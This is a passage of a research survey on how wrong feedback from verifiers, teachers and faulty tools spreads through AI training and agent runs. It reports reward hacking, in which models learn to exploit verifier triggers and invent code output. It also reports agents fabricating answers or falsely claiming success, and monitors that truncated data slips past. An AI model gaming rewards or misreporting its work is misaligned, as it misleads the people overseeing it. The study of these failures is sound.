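The balance does not hold for rules with two premises. Suppose there are 100 rules, each for a different report, and each has the form "if a firm is a bank, and banks must file this report, then the firm must file it." A false "yes" to "is this firm a bank?" can corrupt one fact in each rule. The program avoids the question only if it has already settled both other facts in at least one rule. The average damage is about 9 wrong facts, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of rules.

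Matching records also amplifies errors, because each inference involves three pairs. Gui and Shen simulated 100 records of one paper with an oracle that got 10 per cent of the pairs wrong. The program got 17.4 per cent of the final decisions wrong when it first compared one record with all the others, and 45.8 per cent wrong when it used a random order.

They then used 62,423 real answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, about pairs of citations of the same paper. Of these answers, 6.6 per cent were wrong. To test the assumption that errors are independent, they moved the same number of errors to random pairs within each paper and repeated the analysis. The table gives the number of wrong final decisions per wrong answer.

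| Order of the questions | Model's own errors | Same number of errors, moved at random |
|---|---|---|
| One record against all others | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| Random | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| Most similar pairs first | 0.85 | 3.48 |

Asking about the most similar pairs first was the best order with the model's real errors, but nearly the worst with errors simulated by random flips. A researcher who used only the simulation would therefore have rejected the best strategy. The model seldom made mistakes on similar pairs, and its error rate was only 2.2 per cent on the pairs this order needed.

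### A reporter that may be lying

The calculations so far assume that the user knows roughly how often the oracle errs. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested what language models do when they have to find this out for themselves. In a game, one of two buttons pays a point and the other pays nothing, and a reporter announces the result of each press. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the payouts have swapped, or the reporter has begun to state the opposite of every result, which changes *e* from 0 to 1.

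Further play can't show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same future reports. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent in this position can't do better than guess unless it makes assumptions about the errors or gets better information about the reporter.

Nik Khah provided a verified record, a line giving the actual result of one round next to what the reporter had announced. Under the rules in the prompt, the reporter had been honest for the first four rounds and, if it started lying, would keep lying. The reporter must be honest if the record matches its report and lying if it doesn't.

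Combining the two possible changes gives four situations, and the reports reverse in two of them. Within each pair, the histories were identical character for character except for the record. The model had to answer with one letter, without writing out any reasoning. Each figure below comes from 256 prompts, made from 64 games in four wordings each.

| Model | Honest reporter accused, payouts unchanged | Honest reporter accused, payouts swapped | Liar caught, payouts unchanged | Liar caught, payouts swapped |
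|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16% | 24% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 48% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The models caught almost every liar but also accused many honest reporters, even when nothing in the game had changed. For two of the models, the record that proved the reporter honest seems to have made false accusations more common in that situation. With no record and no reversal in the reports, Qwen 72B called the reporter a liar 19 per cent of the time, and Llama 16 per cent. When the reports had reversed, the record helped. Qwen 72B accused the reporter every time without it and 58 per cent of the time with it.

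Some of these figures are more reliable than others. In a control condition, the prompt stated whether the reporter was lying, and Nik Khah had decided in advance to distrust results from models that scored below 90 per cent in that condition. With swapped payouts and an honest reporter, Qwen 72B scored 89 per cent and Llama 74 per cent, so their figures of 58 and 48 per cent may partly reflect trouble reading the prompt. Llama's 26 per cent fails another of the study's checks. The 38 per cent for Qwen 72B is the strongest evidence, because that model scored 100 per cent in the matching control. Both figures for the smaller Qwen also pass.

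Irrelevant details affected the verdicts on honest reporters. The Qwen models were 24 to 35 points less accurate when the record described round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's accuracy fell by 21 to 32 points when the letter that stood for "honest" came later in the alphabetical pool. Neither detail changed accuracy on liars by more than about 3 points.

Nik Khah also asked the models which of two new buttons won, after the reporter had announced a result for each. Constant negation destroys no information, so a player who knows that the reporter negates everything should choose the button it reported as losing. In games where a model had correctly identified the liar in a separate prompt, the Qwen models chose the right button only 12 to 20 per cent of the time and Llama 37 to 44 per cent, both worse than guessing.

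The models date from 2024 and had to answer in a single step. A model that could reason at length might well compare the two numbers correctly. Still, the results are another reason to measure false alarms as well as detection, because Qwen 72B caught every oracle that gave false answers and would have received a perfect score on detection alone.

### Teachers who make mistakes

An oracle can do more lasting damage when a system learns from its answers. In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, the oracle is a teacher that watches pairs of short clips, for example of a simulated robot, and picks the better clip in each pair. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and the robot learns to do what the reward model scores highly.

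Human teachers are slow, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with scripted ones that compare clips using their true rewards. The perfect teacher always picks the clip with the higher total reward. The "Mistake" teacher does the same but flips 10 per cent of its answers. Others skip a comparison when both clips are bad, rate close pairs as equal, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

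The "Stoc" teacher, short for stochastic, makes more errors when the choice is hard. If the total rewards of the two clips are *R*₁ and *R*₂, it prefers the first with probability

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

It picks the better clip 99 per cent of the time when the difference is 5, but only 52 per cent of the time when the difference is 0.1. The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested performed fairly well with teachers that skipped questions or declared ties, but often performed badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers.

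Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, tried to find and repair the flipped answers. Their method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the reward model already predicts most of the teacher's choices well, a choice to which it assigns a very low probability may be a mistake.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. The *loss* on an answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the reward model gave to that answer. If the loss on every correct answer is at most ρ, the model gives the correct choice a probability of at least exp(−ρ), and a flipped answer at most 1 − exp(−ρ). The loss on a flipped answer is then at least about

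−ln ρ + ρ/2

If correct answers have a loss of at most ρ = 0.1, flipped ones have a loss of at least 2.35, so the two are easy to separate. RIME keeps answers below a threshold based on this formula, with some extra tolerance early in training. It reverses answers with a loss above 6.9, to which the reward model gave a probability below 0.1 per cent, and ignores the rest. The researchers first train the reward model on a score for exploring new situations, to give it a reasonable start.

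The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, when the teacher flips 30 per cent of its answers.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, score | 431 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking, score | 125 | 301 |
| Pressing a button, success rate | 22% | 80% |
| Hammering a nail, success rate | 9% | 59% |

Results varied widely between runs around these averages, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for RIME's hammering result. RIME also needed more comparisons as the error rate rose. With 10,000 comparisons in the button task, its success rate fell from 99.9 per cent at a 10 per cent error rate to 38.8 per cent at a 30 per cent error rate. Doubling the number of comparisons raised it to 80 per cent.

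Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' choices disagreed with an expert's scoring rule nearly 40 per cent of the time, but RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of their answers. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task and five teachers, and some of the disagreements may have been matters of taste.

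RIME depends on the mistakes being scattered. If a teacher consistently prefers a showy but wrong movement, the reward model will learn that preference as a general pattern. The correct answers will then look like exceptions, and the method may reverse them.

### When flipped rewards only slow learning

Developers now train language models in a similar way, with a verifier in place of the teacher. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR.

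The formula for unequal error rates explains why a model can learn from a verifier that is often wrong. Subtracting the average reward for the problem removes the constant *f*₊, which leaves

*J* × (*r* − average *r*)

If the errors are random, correct answers keep their advantage over wrong ones on average, but the advantage shrinks by the factor *J*. Learning slows down and still goes in the right direction. At *J* = 0 there is nothing to learn, and below zero the model learns to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues derived this result and confirmed it in experiments on writing code. False positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives at the same *J*. (Many training methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds a further factor.)

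A model can learn even when many of its rewards are wrong. According to the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which makes *J* 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76 per cent when all rewards were correct. When half of the rewards were reversed, the model learned nothing.

This does not hold for every model. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30 per cent, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training runs also have a limited budget, so slower learning can mean a worse final result. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

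### Errors that a model learns to exploit

A verifier that always makes the same mistake can teach a model a bad habit, unlike random flips, where nothing the model does makes a false reward more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such consistent mistakes into a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models, one Qwen and one OLMo, and tracked their accuracy against the true answers.

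| Verifier's error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Flips rewards at random | Learning is slower but ends at a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | The model drops the format, then learns normally |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Learning stops early |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Learning stops early |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | The model unlearns arithmetic |

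Gupta and Joshi report that the model got 85.6 per cent of the sums right when trained with a correct verifier, 64.3 per cent with the "Certainly" error, and 0.6 per cent with the "python" error.

The two keywords had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model can write "Certainly!" and then solve the problem properly, but the models that learned to mention Python began to write program code and made up its output because they could not run it. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The verifier rewarded this, so training reinforced the invented outputs and weakened the step-by-step arithmetic.

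The early halts have a different cause. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every answer received a reward of 1 by about step 50. If all the answers to a problem score 1, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

A verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the verifier made very few false-positive errors at first, because the model learned to produce them. The outcome depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model already used it by chance. Gupta and Joshi reported that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

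The same thing happens with verifiers whose errors were not introduced deliberately. The survey describes a language-model judge that tended to approve answers that opened with phrases such as "Thought Process:". After a model was trained against this judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted of that phrase. Some real errors are comparatively harmless. Incomplete tests for short programs raised the apparent score during training by 8.4 points, but they hardly changed accuracy on other problems, and the model did not learn to exploit them.

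Wrong reference answers fall somewhere in between. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with the model's own mistakes, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, by 1.5 points at 10 per cent and 9.8 points at 100 per cent. Gupta and Joshi report that a mathematical correction for random flips failed on these errors, even when it used the true error rates.

Some developers without reference answers use the model's own majority answer instead. This has the same weakness as asking one oracle repeatedly. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem and found that very common answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unpredictable.

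The rewards can be much more accurate than the majority answers they come from. In one experiment in the survey, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. If the majority answer is 12 and the truth is 15, an answer of 9 still correctly gets a reward of 0. But the rewards can become less accurate as the model's answers become more alike. In another experiment, their accuracy fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

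### Why random rewards sometimes help

If rewards are purely random, *J* is zero and the model should learn nothing. But Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain also disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

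The formula still holds. The coin tosses carried no information about which answers were correct, so the improvement must have come from the model or the training method. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a limit on how much a single update can change the model. With random rewards, this limit can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason in a style that resembles program code, which works well on these problems.

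*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that the model had seen the test. It reproduced the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and with rewards based on incorrect majority answers, but found that such rewards helped Llama little or even harmed it. According to the survey, when shown the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the text of 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama 3.8 per cent. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

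*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also compared MATH-500 with newer problems from LiveMathBench. On the newer problems, the gain was marginal, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper suggests that the model had only learned to present its answers in the expected format. Qwen's score does depend on format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can change the starting score considerably, and therefore the apparent gain.

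But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because that study also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, according to Gupta and Joshi. The study argues that clipping is too weak to act as a learning signal by itself and mainly makes the model's word choice less varied. This may help a model that is already fairly good.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also emphasises the model's starting point. When the researchers trained two models on the same answers with the same random rewards, one changed more than the other. They think some random updates happen to reinforce a useful ability that the model already had but seldom used.

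False feedback can improve a model's answers even without training. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B received messages about whether its answers were right before trying again. Its accuracy was lower with false messages than with real ones, but still higher than its normal accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the model usually kept its answers to easy questions whatever the message, while on hard questions that it kept getting wrong, a message that the answer was incorrect happened to be true.

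These results make any experiment with a falsified verifier harder to interpret. If a model improves although 40 per cent of its rewards are wrong, it may have learned from the other 60 per cent or improved for reasons unrelated to the rewards. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend adding a comparison run with purely random rewards, testing more than one family of models, and using test problems published after the models were trained.

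## Measures that reduce propagated errors

To keep false results out of an agent's answers, developers can have the agent reason before it acts, instruct it not to invent values, check its work with separate software, or train it on failures. Each of these measures can reduce wrong answers, but an agent can also give fewer wrong answers by answering less often, so the number of correct answers lost matters too.

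Gurram compares a safeguard with *random abstention*, which means withholding answers at random. If an agent is right in a share *c* of its runs and wrong in a share *w*, random abstention removes both kinds of answer in proportion, so each wrong answer avoided costs on average

*c* / *w*

correct ones. In the main experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, agents with faulty tools were right in 45.6 per cent of runs and fabricated an answer in 17.3 per cent. Random abstention would sacrifice 2.6 correct answers for each fabrication it prevented, and a useful measure has to do better than that.

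### Reasoning and an honesty instruction

Kaynar and colleagues repeated this experiment under several other conditions. The last column of the table covers only the runs assigned partial data, such as a dataset with half its rows missing.

| Condition | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 25.6% | 28.9% | 45.5% | 52% |
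| Baseline | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% | 38.3% |
| Honesty instruction | 13.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 40% |
| Monitor with three final checks | 13.4% | 31.9% | 54.7% | 40.7% |
| Monitor with four final checks | 10.8% | 33.0% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

In the baseline, the agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted. When they didn't, fabrication rose for every agent and every type of error, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The extra fabrications replaced honest failures. Reasoning therefore seems to help agents decide whether to accept a result. For example, an agent that remarks that a table looks incomplete may decide not to use it.

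Reasoning helped agents find correct answers in *Beyond Function Calling*, where every task with a faulty tool can still be solved. Qwen3.5 35B solved 41.9 per cent of the tasks with reasoning and 37.2 per cent without it. But reasoning can also lead a model to reject correct results, as in the calculator experiment by Sun and colleagues. The table doesn't measure how often this happens with working tools, because it covers only runs with an assigned error.

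The honesty instruction, a short addition to the prompt, told the agents to say when data was unavailable and never to invent values. Fabrication fell by 3.6 points and correct answers by 0.7, a loss of only 0.2 correct answers for each fabrication avoided. Most of the improvement came in cases with explicit errors. Fabrication fell from 15 to 6 per cent after a denied permission and from 13 to 7 per cent after a request to log in, but it didn't fall with partial data. The instruction affects what an agent tells the user once it knows that data is missing, and an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole doesn't know that any is missing.

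### A monitor with four final checks

The *monitor* is a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, combined with ordinary code. Once an error message appears in a run, the monitor reviews each later step and can send the agent advice up to five times. For example, it may recommend another source after a denied permission, or stop the agent from repeating a call that keeps failing. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor applies four checks. In the examples below, the agent has to add up the hours on a time sheet, and the correct total is 37.

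| Check | What it does | Example of an answer it sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Recalculates a sum, average or count from the rows the agent retrieved | "36 hours", when the rows add up to 37 |
| Grounding | Looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs | "41 hours", when no output contains 41 |
| Restatement | Asks for the result if the answer contains no value to check | "I have added up the hours" |
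| Drift | Asks the language model whether the answer addresses the question | The average per day instead of the total |

Code performs every check except the one for drift. It recomputes totals before the grounding check can reject an answer, because a correct total such as 37 often appears in none of the tool outputs. The agent may revise a rejected answer once and resubmit it, so a correct answer can still be accepted after a mistaken rejection.

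Kaynar and colleagues arrived at this design after an early version that only asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated. The model ended up judging correctness with no way to verify it. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

The final version reduced fabrication by 6.5 points and raised correct answers by 10.7, so the improvement can't come from abstention. The two Llama models gained most, from 19 to 39 per cent correct for the smaller one and from 33 to 55 per cent for the larger. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Random abstention would have lowered its correct answers by about 23 points for the same reduction in fabrication. The recomputation check caused some losses because it misread tasks that asked for a derived value, such as a total converted to another currency,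 and rejected correct answers.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the final checks. The monitor used a stronger model than any of the agents and advised them during the run, so the weaker agents may have benefited mainly from a better model's help. The monitor also added a lot of computation, making an average of 6.4 model calls per run while the agents took 11 steps.

### When half the rows are missing

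The monitor was much less effective against partial data. Suppose the tool truncates the four-day time sheet, as in the earlier example, and returns only Monday's 8 hours and Tuesday's 9. The agent adds them and answers "17 hours".

The monitor's code recalculates 8 + 9 and also gets 17. The answer states a value, so nothing needs restating, and it addresses the question, so it hasn't drifted. The answer passes every check because the checks compare it only with the question and the data the agent received. The monitor's advice doesn't help either, because it starts only after an error appears, and a truncated table contains no error message. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted.

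The agent could detect the error by counting the time sheet's rows with a separate query. The count would be 4, but the agent has only 2 rows. The truncation operator in these experiments leaves single-row results unchanged, so it would not alter the count. If the rows were missing from the database itself, however, the count would also be 2, and the agent would need a second source, such as a payroll record that shows 37 hours.

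These checks require additional calls and can raise false alarms, for instance if someone adds a row between the two queries or the payroll record leaves out unpaid hours. The tool could instead label its output "rows 1 to 2 of 4", which would take fewer calls and make the silent error explicit. In the payload test described earlier, agents fabricated less than half as often after a notice of unavailable data as after misleading partial data. A labelled partial table might not work as well as that notice, because it still gives the agent numbers to add up.

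### A monitor that mostly withholds answers

Gurram's monitor withholds the agent's answer if the agent's calls have produced two errors, or if the answer contains a number that doesn't appear in any tool output. The monitor uses no language model and takes about seven millionths of a second per run.

On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8 to 32.8 per cent. Withholding a third of the answers at random would have reduced it to 37.1 per cent, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to withhold. The rule about two errors was fairly accurate, but the rule about numbers was worse than chance, partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported values.

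The figures above come from Gurram's crude word comparison, and the small advantage they show disappeared when the more reliable grading program scored 475 of the tasks. By that grading, the agent had 144 correct answers without the monitor and 41 with it. The monitor withheld answers to 186 tasks. In the runs without it, the agent answered 100 of those tasks wrongly and 86 correctly. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the difference is chance variation between the two sets of runs, but the result gives no reason to use this monitor. Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools.

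The monitor also did not detect injected errors. Gurram's wrong arguments were valid, so the tool had no reason to report an error. The rule about two errors took effect in 3.2 per cent of runs with one of these arguments, compared with 3.5 per cent of runs on the same tasks without one. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments of each call with the user's request, which would stop this kind of error before the tool runs. In a replay, such a check separated the altered runs from the clean ones, but partly because the injector creates exactly the mismatch that the check looks for.

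### Hints and further attempts

*Beyond Function Calling* tested five models on 200 tasks to measure how much agents gain from knowing what is wrong with their tools. After an agent failed a task, it received either ten more rounds to try again or a brief hint about the problem with the tools. The extra rounds raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the hints raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, solved 52 per cent of the tasks with the extra rounds and 84 per cent with hints. The hints recovered most of the 35 to 50 points that the agents had lost because of the faulty tools.

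The paper concludes that agents fail mainly because they don't recognise the problem. This fits its observation that almost half of failed runs ended after many further tool calls that achieved nothing. But in the planning experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, a note that identified an error without supplying the right value had no clear effect. The paper's hints probably worked better because every task had a solution available to the agent, often just a retry or a change of format.

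Neither measure is ready for use, because both require someone to know that the agent has failed, and the hint also requires knowing why. The test gave only failed tasks a second attempt, so it couldn't show whether the measures would turn correct answers into wrong ones.

Agents also differ in what they can do with a diagnosis. Kaynar and colleagues let agents restore the permissions of a blocked file, which the baseline rules prevented. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent, but the smaller Llama's rose only from 0 to 4.2 per cent, although both could read the same error message. Outside a test environment, an agent that can change permissions might also remove a restriction that someone set on purpose.

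### Training on injected failures

Developers can also train a model on failures so that it learns to recover without outside help. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained four models on more than 50,000 example runs, many of which contained a tool failure followed by a recovery. In use, the system also looks up the most similar failure in a bank of about 55 examples and applies its remedy. The recovery rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 21.8 to 79.8 per cent, and the share of failures after which it falsely claimed success fell from 82.4 to 19.3 per cent. Without the example bank, the recovery rate was 48.6 per cent, so more than half of the gain depended on the lookup.

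*PALADIN* also reports a test with errors absent from the example bank, but it is weak evidence that the system can recover from unfamiliar errors. The recovery rates for the four models match those in the main test after rounding, so they may not be separate measurements. Errors missing from the bank could also have occurred in the training runs. The headline claim that the system keeps 95.2 per cent of its performance concerns unfamiliar tools, not unfamiliar errors.

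In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of training and written guidance separately. They trained Qwen3-4B on simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 40 per cent chance of an error, up to five random errors per run. In some runs the agent could recover by retrying, in others it had to switch tools, and in some it could not succeed at all. The guidance listed alternative tools, rules for retrying and giving up, and how often earlier runs had recovered from each type of error. The table shows the results on 402 tasks not used in training.

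| | Success with tool errors | Success without tool errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.1% | 64.3% |
| Training | 26.4% | 64.5% |
| Guidance | 36.9% | 65.3% |
| Both | 40.8% | 63.9% |

Success with working tools hardly changed, so the agents probably didn't begin to reject many correct results. The guidance helped most with explicit errors, where it told the agent how to respond to a message it had already seen. With server errors, for example, success rose from 6.2 to 31.2 per cent. With partial data it rose from 20.6 to 29.1 per cent, but with factually wrong results it fell from 33.8 to 29.2 per cent. Adding training to the guidance raised success with wrong results to 39.8 per cent, which suggests that training affected more than the response to error messages. But Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, so a second run might give different results.

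All nine types of error in this test had also occurred in training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested a model on types of error that were absent from its training. They trained a small Qwen model on examples with typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions, but no tool failures. They then tested it with six kinds of explicit failure, such as a timeout or a rejected login. They had predicted that the training would not help with these. The failures lowered the performance of a similar model trained on clean examples, and the training closed about 27 per cent of that gap, with no loss of accuracy on clean tasks.

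This is the best evidence that training can help with unfamiliar types of error, but the training was easy to transfer to this test. The first tool call always failed, and the agent got full credit if it then made a correct call. A model that always tries again would therefore do well without understanding the errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to greater persistence. The test contained no false values in a normal format, so it doesn't show that such training would help with silent errors.

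In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) included truncated and misleading results in training, along with unclear requests from users. They added more errors only when the model did almost as well with them as without. They then tested two Qwen models on a separate benchmark, *AgentNoiseBench* (2026). Success on retail tasks rose from 31.8 to 36.4 per cent for the smaller model and from 37.7 to 43.2 per cent for the larger, compared with the same training without errors. Both models also improved in the other five areas tested. A separate benchmark is a better test than the errors injected during training, but several of the same researchers worked on both the training method and the benchmark, and the overall scores don't show which errors the models had learned to handle.

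### Learning the injector's habits

A model trained on injected errors may learn how the injector behaves instead of how to recover. If every error disappears on the second call, for instance, the model can learn to repeat every call. Designers can also build knowledge of the injector into a safeguard. The monitor of Kaynar and colleagues has instructions for the types of error that their injector produces. These include the rule that persistent errors never clear on a retry, which is true in their experiment because the injector was built that way.

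In *Bench2Robust*, the untrained model succeeded on 23.2 per cent of the full set of 1,339 tasks. The list of alternative tools and the general rules raised this to 33.7 per cent. Adding statistics on the outcomes of earlier runs, updated after every test run, raised it to 41.6 per cent. So 7.9 of the 18.4 points gained came from experience with this particular injector. Such statistics could be just as useful with a real service, but the developer would have to collect them again.

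The objection doesn't fully explain the gains, because training and guidance together still raised success from 53.2 to 62.2 per cent when the researchers reduced the chance of an error from 40 to 5 per cent per call. But training alone, which added 6.3 points on retail tasks, added only 2.7 on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general benchmark of tool calls, even though the injector was the same. Sigdel and Baral (2026) likewise found in *ToolMisuseBench* that methods that used the tools' input formats improved recovery from particular faults, but overall success remained limited.

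*PALADIN* is especially open to the objection because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools and graded the results. A model could score well by imitating the kind of recovery that GPT-5 grades highly.

A held-out test therefore has to change more than the tasks. It should break the patterns that a model could have exploited in training.

| Pattern in training | What the model might learn | Change in the held-out test |
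|---|---|---|
| The first call always fails | To repeat the first call | Errors at later calls, and runs without errors |
| Errors clear on the second call | To retry everything | Persistent errors that require another source |
| Error messages use the same wording | To react to certain phrases | Messages from other software, and silent errors |
| Truncation removes half the rows | To distrust short tables | A single missing row |
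| One model writes the recoveries and grades them | To imitate that model | Known correct answers as the standard for grading |

The test should also include correct results that look suspicious, such as the time sheet of someone who really worked only on Monday and Tuesday. A model that has learned to treat short tables as errors would reject the correct answer of 17 hours. Finally, because extra practice can raise a model's score even if it learns nothing about errors, the comparison model should get the same amount of training on clean tasks, as in the experiments with typing errors and unclear requests.

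## How far the results carry over to real tool failures

Suppose a developer reads that agents often accept a calculator's wrong answer of 988, and wants to know what their own agent will do when the firm's billing service goes wrong by itself. The answer depends on three claims about the experiment, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Injected errors look like real ones | Recorded failures of real tools, to compare the wording, the timing and what happens on a second call |
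| Injected errors occur in realistic proportions | Logs of all tool calls in a working service, with checks for silent errors that nobody noticed |
| Injected errors predict how an agent behaves when tools fail naturally | The same agents, observed with both kinds of failure |

An experiment can support one of these claims without the others. An injector may copy the error message from a real outage word for word but produce it far more often than real tools do. A crude injector could still be a good predictor if the agents misled by its errors are also misled by real ones.

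Proportions matter whenever a study combines several types of error in one score. If type *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of all failures and causes harm *h*ₖ, the average harm per failure is

Σ *w*ₖ*h*ₖ

In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated an answer in 38.3 per cent of runs with partial data and 14.7 per cent of runs with a timeout. If timeouts were nine times as common as partial data, the agents would fabricate in about 17 per cent of cases. If partial data were nine times as common, they would do so in about 36 per cent. Developers who know their own mix of errors can do the same calculation if the study reports each type of error separately.

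### A mix of errors taken from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues based MCP-Injector's mix of errors on public bug reports. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 active repositories of MCP servers, with up to 200 recent issues and pull requests from each. An issue is usually a report of a problem, and a pull request proposes a change to the code. They joined each report with its comments into one thread, then filtered out duplicates, threads in other languages and problems with building the software. GPT-4o sorted the remaining 57,240 threads by type of failure and how long it lasted.

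About three quarters of the threads described no failure. The weights come from the 13,824 that had a clear type and persistence.

| Error | Share of these reports | Permanent, within each type |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 71.2% | 92% |
| Incorrect output | 13.7% | 92% |
| No response | 8.2% | 85% |
| Invalid output | 4.0% | 91% |
| Delayed response | 1.5% | 75% |
| Minor mistake | 1.4% | 92% |

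Two senior researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand. The reported kappa was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence. If these figures measure agreement between the two researchers, they show that the categories are clear, but not how often GPT-4o applied them correctly. The sample took at most five threads from each category, so it included only five of the 9,075 threads in the permanent explicit error category.

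A more serious problem is that the mix reflects how often failures are reported, not how often they occur. A broken server may fail a million calls and produce one report, while a timeout that clears on the second attempt usually produces none. Silent errors may go unreported because nobody notices them. Permanent failures make up 91.3 per cent of the reports and transient ones 0.75 per cent, but if people reported half of all permanent failures and only one in 200 transient ones, the two would be almost equally common.

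Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that bug reports over-represent lasting failures, and they call their mix a stress profile. They compare it with an older study of 520 software faults in NASA missions, in which 61.4 per cent were of a kind that recurs reliably. That supports the idea that lasting faults are common, but the share is well below their own 91 per cent.

Permanent errors made up an even larger share of the errors that took effect (1,896 of the 1,905 in the log) than of the reports, because a permanent error fires on every later call. The reports determined only which errors the injector drew and how long they lasted. The researchers chose the 30-second delay and the share of words to corrupt, so the calibration is no evidence that a corrupted result looks like one from a real server.

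### 1,350 runs and two sizes of model

The experiment combined 25 tasks, two models, three agent frameworks and three random seeds. Each combination ran under the three conditions described earlier (errors, null injector and no injector), for a total of 1,350 runs. The errors cut the task-completion score by 60 per cent.

Between 88 and 97 per cent of runs finished despite the errors, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95 to 100 per cent with the null injector. The agents usually delivered an answer, but a much worse one. In 27 runs with errors, the grader gave a reasonable score to an answer that had little or no support from the tools. One agent did all its unit conversions from memory and got 9.3 out of 10 for task completion. The grader also gave reasonable scores to unsupported answers in 21 runs with the null injector, so the errors didn't cause most of these cases.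 Still, these runs make some agents look more robust than they are.

The paper's title says that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". The evidence comes from two open-weight models in the same family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

| | 20B | 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with the null injector | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Finished with errors | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Average score of finished runs with errors | 3.26 | 3.68 |
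| Injected errors per run | 3.9 | 4.6 |

Iannillo and colleagues compared the share of its clean score that each model kept when errors occurred. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Average scores with errors were about 40 per cent of the clean ones, so the larger model could keep nearly twice the smaller one's share, or hardly anything. The experiment found no benefit from scale but did not rule one out, which is a weaker result than the title suggests.

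The gap in finished runs is also hard to interpret. About half of it existed without any injected errors. Eighteen of the larger model's 20 unfinished runs hit a 50-minute time limit on consumer Apple hardware, so the gap may partly reflect how fast the model ran. The larger model also wrote longer outputs within the same 16,000-token limit and received more errors per run. A developer can learn little from these results about today's leading commercial models.

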